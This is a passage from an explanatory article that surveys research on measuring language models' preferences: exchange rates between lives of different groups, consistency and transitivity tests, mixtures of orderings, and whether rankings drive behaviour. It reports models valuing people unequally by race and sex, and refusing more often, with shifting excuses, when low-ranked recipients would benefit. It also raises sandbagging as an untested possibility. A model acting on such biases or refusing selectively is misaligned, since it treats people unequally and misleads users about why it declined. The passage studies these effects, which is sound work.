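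The two results can both be right. A person who considers all lives equal might still have a slight leaning that shows up only when forced to choose. But if the choice is between one Northlander and five Southlanders, someone who counts every life equally should choose the five. If a model splits evenly there, indifference between the countries cannot be the whole explanation. Either the model has a real leaning or the numbers don't properly affect its choice. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their experiment does not show which.

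### Stability, extrapolation and steering

The neutral option was the last part of a broader study of whether surveys can measure a model's cultural values. Khan and colleagues examined three assumptions by testing five models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

*Stability* means that a model's answers do not depend on incidental features of the survey. The researchers took 180 questions from international opinion polls and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the option's text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

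They also tested judgments that did not mention values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite ends of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated 600 pairs of letters. Changing the number of points on the rating scale significantly shifted the ratings on five of the six dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly shifted them on three, as did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. The result for roles is weaker evidence of instability, because people in those roles might well judge a letter differently.

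*Extrapolation* means that a model's agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts its agreement on others. Models answered a 24-question survey as residents of 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on one or two dimensions matched the grouping based on all six dimensions barely better than chance. But the same was true of the human data, so the problem lies more with short surveys than with language models. Each model answered for only 13 of the 65 countries, which mixes differences between models with differences between countries.

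*Steering* means prompting a model to answer as people in a given country do. Khan and colleagues compared the models' answers with human answers from 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. Optimizing the prompt automatically reduced this to 1.94 times. A country's answers were therefore still closer, on average, to another country's than to those of a model prompted to represent it. Part of the gap may come from comparing individual model answers with national averages, since averages of many people tend to be closer together.

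Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers who run such surveys register their methods in advance, as social scientists do, and have others try to disprove the results. They do not conclude that the surveys are useless.

### Exchange rates in newer models

The pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium later applied a similar method to models released in 2025, in a study that Pirate Wires republished. Most of the models again produced unequal rates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash valued most racial groups almost equally but valued white people far less, and GPT-5 valued them at about a twentieth of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one. All the models favored women over men, by 4.35 to 1 in GPT-5 Mini and about 1.5 to 1 in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only Grok 4 Fast was close to equal across both race and sex.

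The results show that the original finding extends to models other than GPT-4o. They also show a framing effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of all the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second from last, although the two terms refer to largely the same people. The rates seem to depend partly on how approving or hostile a label sounds, so a difference between two groups' rates may partly result from the labels used for them.

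### Which findings survive rewording

Mazeika and colleagues ran their own stability checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. They also placed the questions after long software engineering tasks. The utilities from the different versions of the questions correlated strongly, and GPT-4o-mini's utilities barely drifted as the engineering text grew longer.

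These checks do not contradict nostalgebraist's result, because they changed how the prompt asked for a preference, while nostalgebraist changed what each option said would happen. A correlation can also stay high when an exchange rate changes a lot. Take the scores for saving 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 people from Northland and from Southland, with the slope of 0.5 and the 5-to-1 rate from before. If a new wording removed the difference between the countries but kept the slope, the old and new scores would still correlate at about 0.95, because most of the variation comes from the number of people.

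Broad rankings are the most reliable finding. A model that prefers a cure to a coffee mug under one wording will almost certainly do so under another, and a single scale still fits newer models' choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same fitting method, and all 28 of its fitted rankings predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. Even so, Chawla and colleagues predict choices better with several orderings than with one.

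Rankings of groups of people are less reliable. GPT-4o's unequal treatment of countries reappeared on Khan's four-point scale, and nostalgebraist thought some of the ranking might persist. But adding a neutral option eliminated the unequal treatment, and a change of label moved one group from the top of Claude Haiku 4.5's ranking to near the bottom.

The magnitudes are not stable. Spelling out the consequences shrank the ratios sharply, and Mazeika reported that letting models reason before they answered brought the rates much closer to 1. Mazeika accepted that a model has no single utility function in this sense, and compared the quick and reasoned answers to a person's fast and slow thinking. A program that used the quick answers to weigh lives, or even to set a price on the traveller's sleep, would rely on the magnitudes, which are the part of the measurement that changes most with the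 wording.

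## Testing whether a model's answers fit one utility function

A model's answers can conflict with one another even when the wording stays the same. Any utility function that a program fits to them will then fail to reproduce some of them. Researchers can look for such conflicts without knowing the right answer to any question. One test from 2026 uses dollar amounts that models gave when answering in place of a described person. Another uses models' own choices between pairs of items.

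### Two ways to reach the same dollar amount

Ford and colleagues gave each model a short description of someone's preferences, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority", and asked it two kinds of question. In an *item question*, the model estimates the most that the person would pay for a flight, with no price listed. In a *comparison question*, the model is given two flights with their prices and gives the number of dollars to add to the second price so that the person would like both offers equally. A negative number means the second flight would have to be cheaper.

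If a single utility function U lies behind the answers, each has an exact meaning. Let flight x cost p and flight y cost q, and give buying nothing a utility of 0. The most the person would pay for x is the price v at which U(x) − v = 0, so v = U(x). In the comparison question, the answer r satisfies

U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p, so r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

The answer is therefore the difference in utility between the two offers. Two checks follow.

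- *Path check.* The direct comparison of offers a and b must equal the comparison of a with some third offer m plus the comparison of m with b. The utility of m enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels.
- *Valuation check.* The direct comparison must equal the difference between the two item answers after subtracting each flight's price.

Suppose a stand-in values one flight at $300 and another at $400, and the prices are $220 and $360. The first offer is worth $80 more than it costs and the second $40 more, so a direct comparison should rate the second offer $40 worse than the first. If the stand-in instead rates it $20 better, the two results differ by $60. A program that relied on the separate valuations would book the first flight, and one that relied on the comparison would book the second.

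Least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors, spreads this conflict evenly. The best-fitting values are $280 and $420, each $20 from what the stand-in said. They imply a comparison of $0, which is also $20 off and means the two offers are tied, although neither way of asking produced a tie.

The path check is a special case of a more general condition. We can draw each offer as a point and each comparison as an arrow labelled with its dollar amount. A single utility function fits all the comparisons if and only if the amounts around every closed loop add up to zero, counting an amount as negative when the loop runs against its arrow. When the condition holds, we can build the function by setting one offer at 0 and giving every other offer the sum of the amounts along any route to it. The choice of route makes no difference because all loops sum to zero.

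Fitting one utility function is a stricter requirement than giving a consistent ranking. Suppose a model values B at $10 more than A, C at $10 more than B, and C at $50 more than A. Its ranking is consistent, with C first, B second and A third. But the first two answers imply that C is worth $20 more than A, and the third puts the difference at $50, so no single utility function fits the dollar amounts.

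### What six models answered

Ford and colleagues ran the checks on flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of a person's preferences for each. They asked every model 300 questions 15 times each, for a total of 4,500 calls per model, and collected the answers on July 27 and 28, 2026. Each prompt contained only the description and one question, so a model could not see its earlier answers.

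For each combination of model, domain and description, they also looked for the utility function that best fit all the average answers at once. They let each flight, apartment or hotel room take any value, so a bad fit can't come from assuming, as LISTEN-U does, that utility is a weighted sum of features. To see how large a misfit chance alone would produce, they then simulated answers that followed one utility function, with as much random variation as the real ones.

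Five of the six models failed this overall test in all nine groups, and Qwen failed it in four. In the table, "misfit" is the typical error of the best-fitting utility function, as a percentage of listed prices. The other columns show how often each check found a difference too large to be due to chance, and how often answers in the valuation check clearly favored opposite offers.

| Model | Misfit: flights | Misfit: apartments | Misfit: hotels | Path check failed | Valuation check failed | Choice reversed |
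|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

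On flights and hotels, Qwen's misfit was the largest of the six models, but its answers to the same question varied so much that chance could often account for the misfit. Its low failure rates therefore don't show that its answers were consistent.

The hotel misfits are large, but they are hard to compare with the flight misfits. The hotel questions involved only three kinds of room, rated from 0.5 to 5 stars, at $100, $550 or $1,000 a night. Three values had to fit 23 average answers, whereas the flight questions left 19 values free to fit 38. The large hotel misfits also seldom changed which offer came out ahead. Reversals were more common for flights. A small error can reverse the order of two nearly equal offers, and Claude Opus 4.8 had five reversals in 18 flight comparisons despite an average misfit of only about $17.

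On the path check, errors were smaller and reversals were rare. But errors grew when Ford and colleagues divided one change, such as a shorter flight, into many small steps. For example, a stand-in's answers might put four hours less travel at $100 but every 15 minutes at $10, which adds up to $160. GPT-OSS 120B's total differed from its direct answer by an average of 8.3% of the price with two steps and 36.2% with 16. For GPT-5.5, the difference rose from 5.8% to 11.6%. This extra experiment covered only four such changes, so it doesn't establish how errors grow in general.

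The results don't show which kind of question gives answers closer to what a person wants. Unlike the item questions, the comparison questions list prices, which may influence the answers, but Ford and colleagues did not test for this.

A traveller with a limited budget can also fail the valuation check without making a mistake. Suppose she has only $250 and would spend all of it on either of two flights, so her item answers are equal. If both flights cost $120, she might still pay $60 more for the better one, and her answers would then conflict by $60. One of the apartment descriptions mentions a "reasonable rental budget", so a model that accounted for that budget could fail in the same way. This explanation is less convincing for the hotel results, since none of the hotel descriptions sets a budget.

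### Conflict that averaging leaves in place

Each of the 15 answers to a question has three parts: the value that the best-fitting utility function implies, a fixed discrepancy δ for that question, and random noise. Only the noise shrinks with repetition. If a domain has Q questions and r free values, and single answers have standard deviation σ, the expected squared misfit after n repetitions is

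[(Q − r) / Q] × σ²/n + average of δ².

For flights, Q is 38 and r is 19. Suppose σ is $30 and the discrepancies are typically $15. The misfit is then about $16.0 with 15 repetitions and about $15.0 with 1,500. No number of repetitions would reduce it below $15.

More samples make the averages more precise, so a program may assign more confidence to a function that fits badly. LISTEN and LILO never combine these two kinds of dollar question, so the audit doesn't measure their errors. But it shows the risk of fitting one function to several kinds of judgment and treating every disagreement as noise.

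Designers could infer dollar amounts from a model's choices instead of asking for them. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Reusens and colleagues had models choose between pairs of hotel rooms at varying prices, then used the choices to calculate what each feature was worth. Larger models mostly gave sensible results, but the values differed greatly between models and shifted with the experimental conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's values shifted least. Smaller models often chose based on which option came first.

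### Strong stochastic transitivity

Choices don't reveal dollar amounts directly, but they too can rule out a single utility function. The usual random utility models imply a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a respondent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

P(A over C) ≥ max[ P(A over B), P(B over C) ].

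A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. In the Bradley-Terry model, leads of 0.4 and 1 produce choice rates of 60% and 73%, and their sum, 1.4, produces a rate of 80%.

Now suppose a model has two orderings and draws one at random for each answer.

| Comparison | A-B-C (60% of draws) | B-C-A (40% of draws) | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | A | B | 60% |
| B over C | B | B | 100% |
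| A over C | A | C | 60% |

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the model to pick A over C every time, but it does so only 60% of the time. Each ordering is perfectly consistent, and the conflict appears only in the combined answers. More samples would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

The majority choices in this example still form a ranking, A-B-C, but with three orderings they may not. If a model draws A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Condorcet described the same effect among voters in 1785.

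Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, the newest from spring 2026. Each model compared every pair among 50 items on four subjects, choosing the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the longer-lived of two radioactive isotopes, or which of two people a runaway self-driving car should sacrifice. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which the public judged such dilemmas.

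GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

For each model and subject, the researchers calculated how far, on average, the rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then simulated the shortfall that a single ordering with random noise would produce. The real shortfall was larger in nearly every case. The shortfall remained statistically significant when they analyzed each prompt wording and each order of presentation separately, so mixing different prompts cannot explain it.

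Statistical significance is a poor guide to effect size here. For OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, the typical shortfall exceeded the simulated one by 9.2 percentage points. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city sizes, the excess was 0.02 points, which is too small to matter in practice.

A model can also fail the test and still have a single utility function, because the test assumes that every option has the same amount of noise. Thurstone's general formula lets the noise differ. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 1, 0 and −0.5, with a noise level of 0.1 for A and B but 5 for C. Then A beats B almost always, B beats C 54% of the time, and A beats C 62% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity fails badly even though one set of scores produces all three results.

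### A mixture of orderings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model resembles a parliament. Its training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and many people with different standards rated its replies. Each answer may therefore come from one of several consistent points of view. Their statistical model allows up to five orderings. Ordering k has a share π_k of the answers, a score θ_ik for each item i, and a probability α_k of a coin flip:

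P(i over j) = Σ π_k × { α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / [1 + e^−(θ_ik − θ_jk)] }.

The result is summarized as an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π_k log π_k), where π_k is the share of ordering k. This measure gives little weight to rare orderings. Two orderings with shares of 60% and 40% count as 1.96. An asterisk marks fits where the estimation procedure did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City sizes | Half-lives |
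|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

The mixture usually predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. Its advantage was largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and cities, even though several models appeared to have three or more orderings there. Values near 5 also need caution, because five is the maximum the researchers allowed and their method recovered five orderings less reliably than smaller numbers in tests on artificial data. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 may mean only that its moral choices don't fit any small set of orderings.

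On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B's answers fit a single ordering, which favored saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The human answers split into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma's, and another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives over children. Because the human answers came from many people, their mixture may mostly reflect disagreement between people, whereas a mixture within one model reflects inconsistency in that model's answers.

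Gemma 4 31B failed the test of strong stochastic transitivity on the moral dilemmas under every prompt wording and order, with a typical excess of 3.3 percentage points. A single ordering in this statistical model always satisfies that condition, even with coin flips added, so the single ordering fitted to Gemma's answers doesn't explain their inconsistencies. OLMo's half-life answers were also fitted with one ordering and had an excess of 7.7 points.

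### Several orderings of the same facts

City populations have only one correct order, but four of the seven models seemed to have at least two orderings of the cities. Denver is the 19th-largest American city. DeepSeek-R1 ranked it 3rd in two orderings that together produced 41% of its answers, and 41st in its most common ordering. Qwen 2.5's rankings of Louisville were similarly inconsistent.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that multiple orderings can arise from a plurality of values in moral questions and from persistent confusion about particular items in factual ones. The number of orderings alone does not show which cause produced them. A model confused about what "executive" implies in a traffic accident could produce several moral orderings for the same reason that DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver in several positions.

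Having a single ordering also isn't evidence that a model knows the subject. The researchers suspect that some models had only one ordering of half-lives because they knew too little to have competing orderings.

The content of the orderings is better evidence of different values than their number is. If one ordering consistently puts vulnerable people first and another consistently puts high-status people first, different values are a plausible explanation. Gemma 3 12B's orderings are harder to explain this way, since one of them has pregnant women saved but a child in a stroller sacrificed. Chawla and colleagues have no independent evidence that the orderings correspond to anything inside the models, and they note that their method can't distinguish several orderings from noise that affects related items together.

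### Rankings that appear only in the average

A November 2026 study supports the mixture account less well. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models judge which of two acts was morally worse. They used six sets of questions that differed in severity. Each set contained seven acts, each violating a different principle, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others' physical safety. The researchers presented each set in two orders, which gave 60 sets of answers across the five models. They read each model's probabilities for the two answers directly, so they didn't need repeated samples.

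The more probable answers formed a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. Every choice in the ranking had a probability of at least 90% in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. Some mixture of rankings could reproduce the exact probabilities in only 13 sets.

The mixture test rests on a simple fact. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. A mixture must therefore satisfy

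P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

With three options, a mixture of rankings can produce any choice probabilities that satisfy these inequalities. For seven acts, Wasson and colleagues checked directly whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings matched the probabilities.

A nearly perfect respondent can fail this test. If it picks A over B and B over C 99.9% of the time but A over C 99% of the time, the left side is 1.008, just over the limit of 1. The 47 failures are evidence against an exact mixture, but some may be too small to matter, and we can't tell from the count how many. The two studies also tested different models. Wasson and colleagues switched off reasoning, while Chawla and colleagues let reasoning models think before answering.

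Averaging made the models look far more orderly. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a single ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. These averages also passed the mixture test. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets.

This is partly because the average of several mixtures is always another mixture, so averaging can make failing answers pass the mixture test but can never make passing answers fail. Chawla and colleagues looked for inconsistency under each prompt separately, but they fitted their mixtures to answers combined across prompts and presentation orders, so some of the orderings in those mixtures may come from different prompts rather than different points of view.

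Reversing the presentation order in the moral judgments changed the ranking, or the particular violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst act in one order and the second least bad in the other. Averaging the two orders would have hidden this inconsistency in the model's judgments.

Simpler choices can produce much more consistent rankings. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) described investments by two numbers, expected return and risk, and found that the choices of the 12 models they tested were transitive or very nearly so. The strength of a preference was less stable. Moving an option to another position could change its apparent value, and adding a plainly worse third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

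### Human inconsistency

People also give conflicting answers, so it is fair to judge a model standing in for a person by how often a person would do the same. The closest human parallel to the valuation check is the preference reversal. In an example from *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), one lottery pays $23.50 with a 19% chance and another pays $4.75 with a 94% chance. Both pay about $4.47 on average. Most people choose the safer lottery, yet put a higher dollar value on the riskier one. The paper attributes this to the riskier lottery being harder to compare with money, which distorts its valuation more.

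Random errors can also produce reversals. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes how researchers account for this by comparing the share of people who choose the safer lottery but value the riskier one more highly with the share who do the opposite. If choices and valuations were equally noisy and their errors independent, the two shares would be equal.

The classic evidence of inconsistency in human choices alone comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969). One set of gambles in the paper went in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The chances look almost the same between neighbouring gambles, so a person may choose the larger prize. The difference in chances is obvious between the first and last gambles, so the same person may switch to the safer one. These choices form a predictable cycle. The traveller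 could make the same kind of cycle with flights, accepting a departure half an hour earlier to save $15 each time but refusing to leave at 6:00 instead of 9:00 to save $90.

In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) questioned how common such cycles are. They reconsidered Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the data sets were consistent with a mixture of transitive orderings. Someone whose ranking changes from day to day can be consistent on each day and still produce a cycle in their majority choices over the week. Such a cycle therefore does not prove that the person ever had intransitive preferences.

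That conclusion has critics. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts the assumption that a person draws an ordering at random for each choice with another way of analyzing the same data. Ranyard and Taylor report a review of six repetitions of Tversky's lottery task in which many individuals violated even weak stochastic transitivity, the requirement that majority choices form a ranking. A mixture could still account for some of those violations, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The mixture test is also lenient in that a respondent who flips a coin for every answer always passes it.

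*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, July 2026) reports results from Tversky's test for 20 open-weight models, including several versions of Llama 2 and 3 and Qwen 3, on five sets of gambles of this kind. Among 6,000 groups of three gambles, 222 showed the cycle that Tversky described in people and 108 showed the opposite one. The models violated transitivity far more often than people had in earlier experiments with these gambles. The models were mostly older ones and had to answer without reasoning first, so current models may do better.

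Neither Ford and colleagues nor anyone they cite has asked both models and the people the models stand in for the same dollar questions, so it is unknown whether a $60 conflict in a stand-in's answers is worse than the conflict in the traveller's own answers would be.

A scaffold can remind a model of its earlier answers, but in tests by Song and colleagues this made the models' choices less likely to form a ranking. They tried it with 12 of their models, showing each one its ten most recent choices before every new one. They tested each model under 30 conditions, combining the five sets of gambles with six ways of writing the chances and prizes. The majority choices formed a ranking in an average of 22.7 of the 30 conditions without the reminder and 11.1 with it.

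## Whether measured utilities predict what a model does

A utility function that fits a model's answers well may still be no guide to its behavior. A ranking is *orderly* if scores fitted to some of the model's choices predict its other choices in the same format. It is *predictive* if the scores also predict what the model will do in a different setting, such as advising a user. It is *motivating* if the model does better work when success would bring about something it ranks highly. For example, a travel agent may rank hotels consistently and recommend the top ones to clients, but work no harder to earn a night in their favorite hotel than in their least favorite.

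### A prize for the best essay

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether models are motivated by the preferences in such rankings. They used Mazeika's method to fit rankings for seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes were political policies or numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Some of those choices were easy to predict because the models almost always preferred saving more members of a group to saving fewer. Policy choices couldn't be predicted this way, but the rankings still predicted 92.1% of them.

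Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The model wrote every piece twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for one from the bottom third. DeepSeek, for example, ranked saving 60 people from Kenya near the top of its list of countries and saving one person from Russia at the bottom.

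Three other models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini) judged which piece was better without seeing the outcomes. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. In the rest, the piece written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time on average, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the high-ranked outcome.

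This result would mean little if the tasks left no room for better work, if the judges couldn't recognize it, or if the models ignored the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three more comparisons with the same tasks and judges. The table shows the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, won by the side named first.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | All |
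|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Plea for maximum effort or no plea | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

In the effort comparison, both prompts promised money for a children's hospital, and one also urged the model to do its best work. The judges preferred the responses to that prompt by a wide margin, so the models could improve and the judges could detect the improvement. The plea made incident reports about 66 words longer, for example, whereas promising a high-ranked outcome added about two words, which could be chance. Promising harmful outcomes, such as funding for bioweapons, lowered quality even after the researchers removed refusals, so the models did process the sentence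 about what winning would bring.

The models were capable of better work, since a plea for effort beat the ordinary prompt. But high-ranked outcomes produced no better work than the ordinary prompt, winning 48.6% of the time. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

### What the null result leaves open

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings do not act as incentives, and that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The interval limits any average effect to about 3.6 percentage points above even odds, compared with 26.8 for the plea.

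A plea for effort, used as a control, is an instruction, and a model trained to follow instructions may respond to it without wanting anything. Among the controls, only the harmful outcomes changed the consequences of success, and they made the work worse. No promise of a good outcome improved the work, so the failure may apply to promised rewards in general, not just to those chosen from these rankings.

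The harmful outcomes also complicate the conclusion, because a bioweapons program did affect the models' work, and the models would presumably have ranked it near the bottom if the researchers had included it in the rankings. Rankings may matter where an outcome resembles something that developers trained the model to refuse. The main data contain a hint of this, since the high-ranked side won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps. Ackerman attributes this to policies, where the models seem to have written worse for the proposals they ranked lowest. Across all the data, however, larger gaps did not reliably produce larger advantages.

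One reader suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes had changed the models' work in the same kind of prompt, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. But a model might balk at any mention of bioweapons without believing that a sponsor exists, so the change in its work does not show that it believed in the rewards.

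Results on other tasks add little evidence. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% of the problems with a high-ranked outcome, 59.5% with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with none. An early version of the plea for effort hadn't raised scores there either, so the test probably couldn't have detected motivation. The researchers also left out the most capable models because of the cost.

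In the competition, a model could pursue an outcome only by writing better. An agent that chooses among actions, such as what advice to give, could favor the outcomes it ranks highly without extra effort.

### Advice, refusals and performance

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied both advice and performance. They tested five frontier models from two companies, which they identify only by letter. They showed the models every pair from a set of 72 possible donation recipients and asked which had the more positive impact on the world. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 with those the models gave when asked to rank a list directly.

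In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 asked which of two recipients to give it to. The models' advice correlated with their rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The rankings clearly predict the advice, but this is an easy test because "Which does more good?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. A model could answer both from the same judgment about charities without having a preference about who gets the money.

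Refusals are less obvious from the wording of the question. When the researchers removed the prompts they had used to make the models answer, all five models refused more often if the choice involved recipients they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). Three of the models also explained their refusals differently, calling the choice a personal decision in 51–61% of refusals involving the lowest-ranked quarter of recipients and in 96–99% of those involving the highest-ranked quarter. A user who sees only one refusal can't notice this pattern.

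To measure performance, Slama and colleagues used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. In the prompts, the user claimed to be in a competition and promised to donate the prize to a named recipient. Two models answered slightly more accurately for recipients they ranked higher, one showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no significant relationship. For the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred recipients and 89.5% for the most preferred, a difference of about 64 questions out of 9,427.

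That model also refused more BoolQ questions when a low-ranked recipient would benefit. In those cases it was more likely to object that answering would be cheating, although every prompt described the same kind of competition. Another model refused more often when a recipient it ranked higher would benefit.

On harder tasks, the researchers compared each model's five favorite recipients with its five least favorite. They found no significant differences on 53 tasks that required tools such as web search, or on 16 hacking challenges. With so few tasks, they could have missed a small effect.

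Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for why the rankings affected advice so much more than performance. Training to be helpful may outweigh a model's preferences, in which case the preferences could still influence its behavior where that training is weaker. Or the rankings may be associations learned from text, which need not affect behavior. Their results don't show which explanation is correct. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so they did not test whether a model would plan to underperform (sandbagging).

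### Choices that the model has to carry out

*Mind the Gap* notes that researchers increasingly observe what models choose in detailed scenarios instead of asking them about their values. Some now also require models to perform the tasks they pick, as *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) did with 20 models from ten companies. Given a choice between a short and a long version of a task, the models picked the short one more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. All 20 had similar preferences, and when choosing which questions to answer, they favored those that involved explaining concepts or troubleshooting.

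*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared such choices with the motivation models reported. The models rated their motivation for each task in one session, then chose between two tasks in another and carried out the one they chose. When a model was given the same choice twice and picked the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. When it switched, the ratings did not differ significantly.

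These reports do predict behavior, but they are about the work itself, whereas Zhou and Ackerman varied only what the work would achieve. A model could therefore have real preferences among tasks and still be indifferent to a sponsor's promises. Ackerman has also suggested that a model's rating of how much it likes a task may amount to a prediction of how well it would do the task.

Choices in one setting can also mispredict choices in another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) 15 tests of the kind economists use, such as dividing money with another person or choosing between cash and a contribution to the environment. The same models then played three games with a scripted partner. The researchers fitted one form of utility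 function to both:

U = *m*[(1 − *a*)X + *a*Y] − *q*|X − Y| + *v*E,

where X is the model's own payoff, Y the partner's and E the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *q* and *v* measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner.

In the tests, all three models had an *a* of about 0.5, which means the partner's money counted as much as the model's own. In the games, *a* was close to 0. Suppose a token put into a common fund returns 0.6 tokens to each player. A model that contributes a token loses 0.4 tokens overall, and its partner gains 0.6. Ignoring equality and the environment, an *a* of 0.5 makes contributing worth 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1, so the model should contribute. At *a* = 0, contributing is worth −0.4, so the model should keep the token.

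In every game, the models earned more for themselves than the tests had predicted. Weights fitted in one game helped predict choices in the others, so the models' behavior in the games wasn't arbitrary. It may have differed from the tests because the word "game" and a running score prompt a model to play to win, while a question about sharing prompts it to be fair.

Explicit instructions made the settings agree better. When Abels and colleagues told the models what to care about, the weights they inferred from the tests and games correlated with the intended weights at 0.83 to 0.92. But even an instruction to care only about the environment produced an average *v* of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. A traveller who tells her stand-in to put emissions first might get very different bookings depending on how the program presents the choice.

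### The costs implied by a diagnosis

Khurram Yamin and colleagues applied a similar approach to medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026). A model reads a description of a patient and can diagnose an illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it states the probability *p* that the patient is ill. Its expected costs are then

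- (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm, if it diagnoses the illness,
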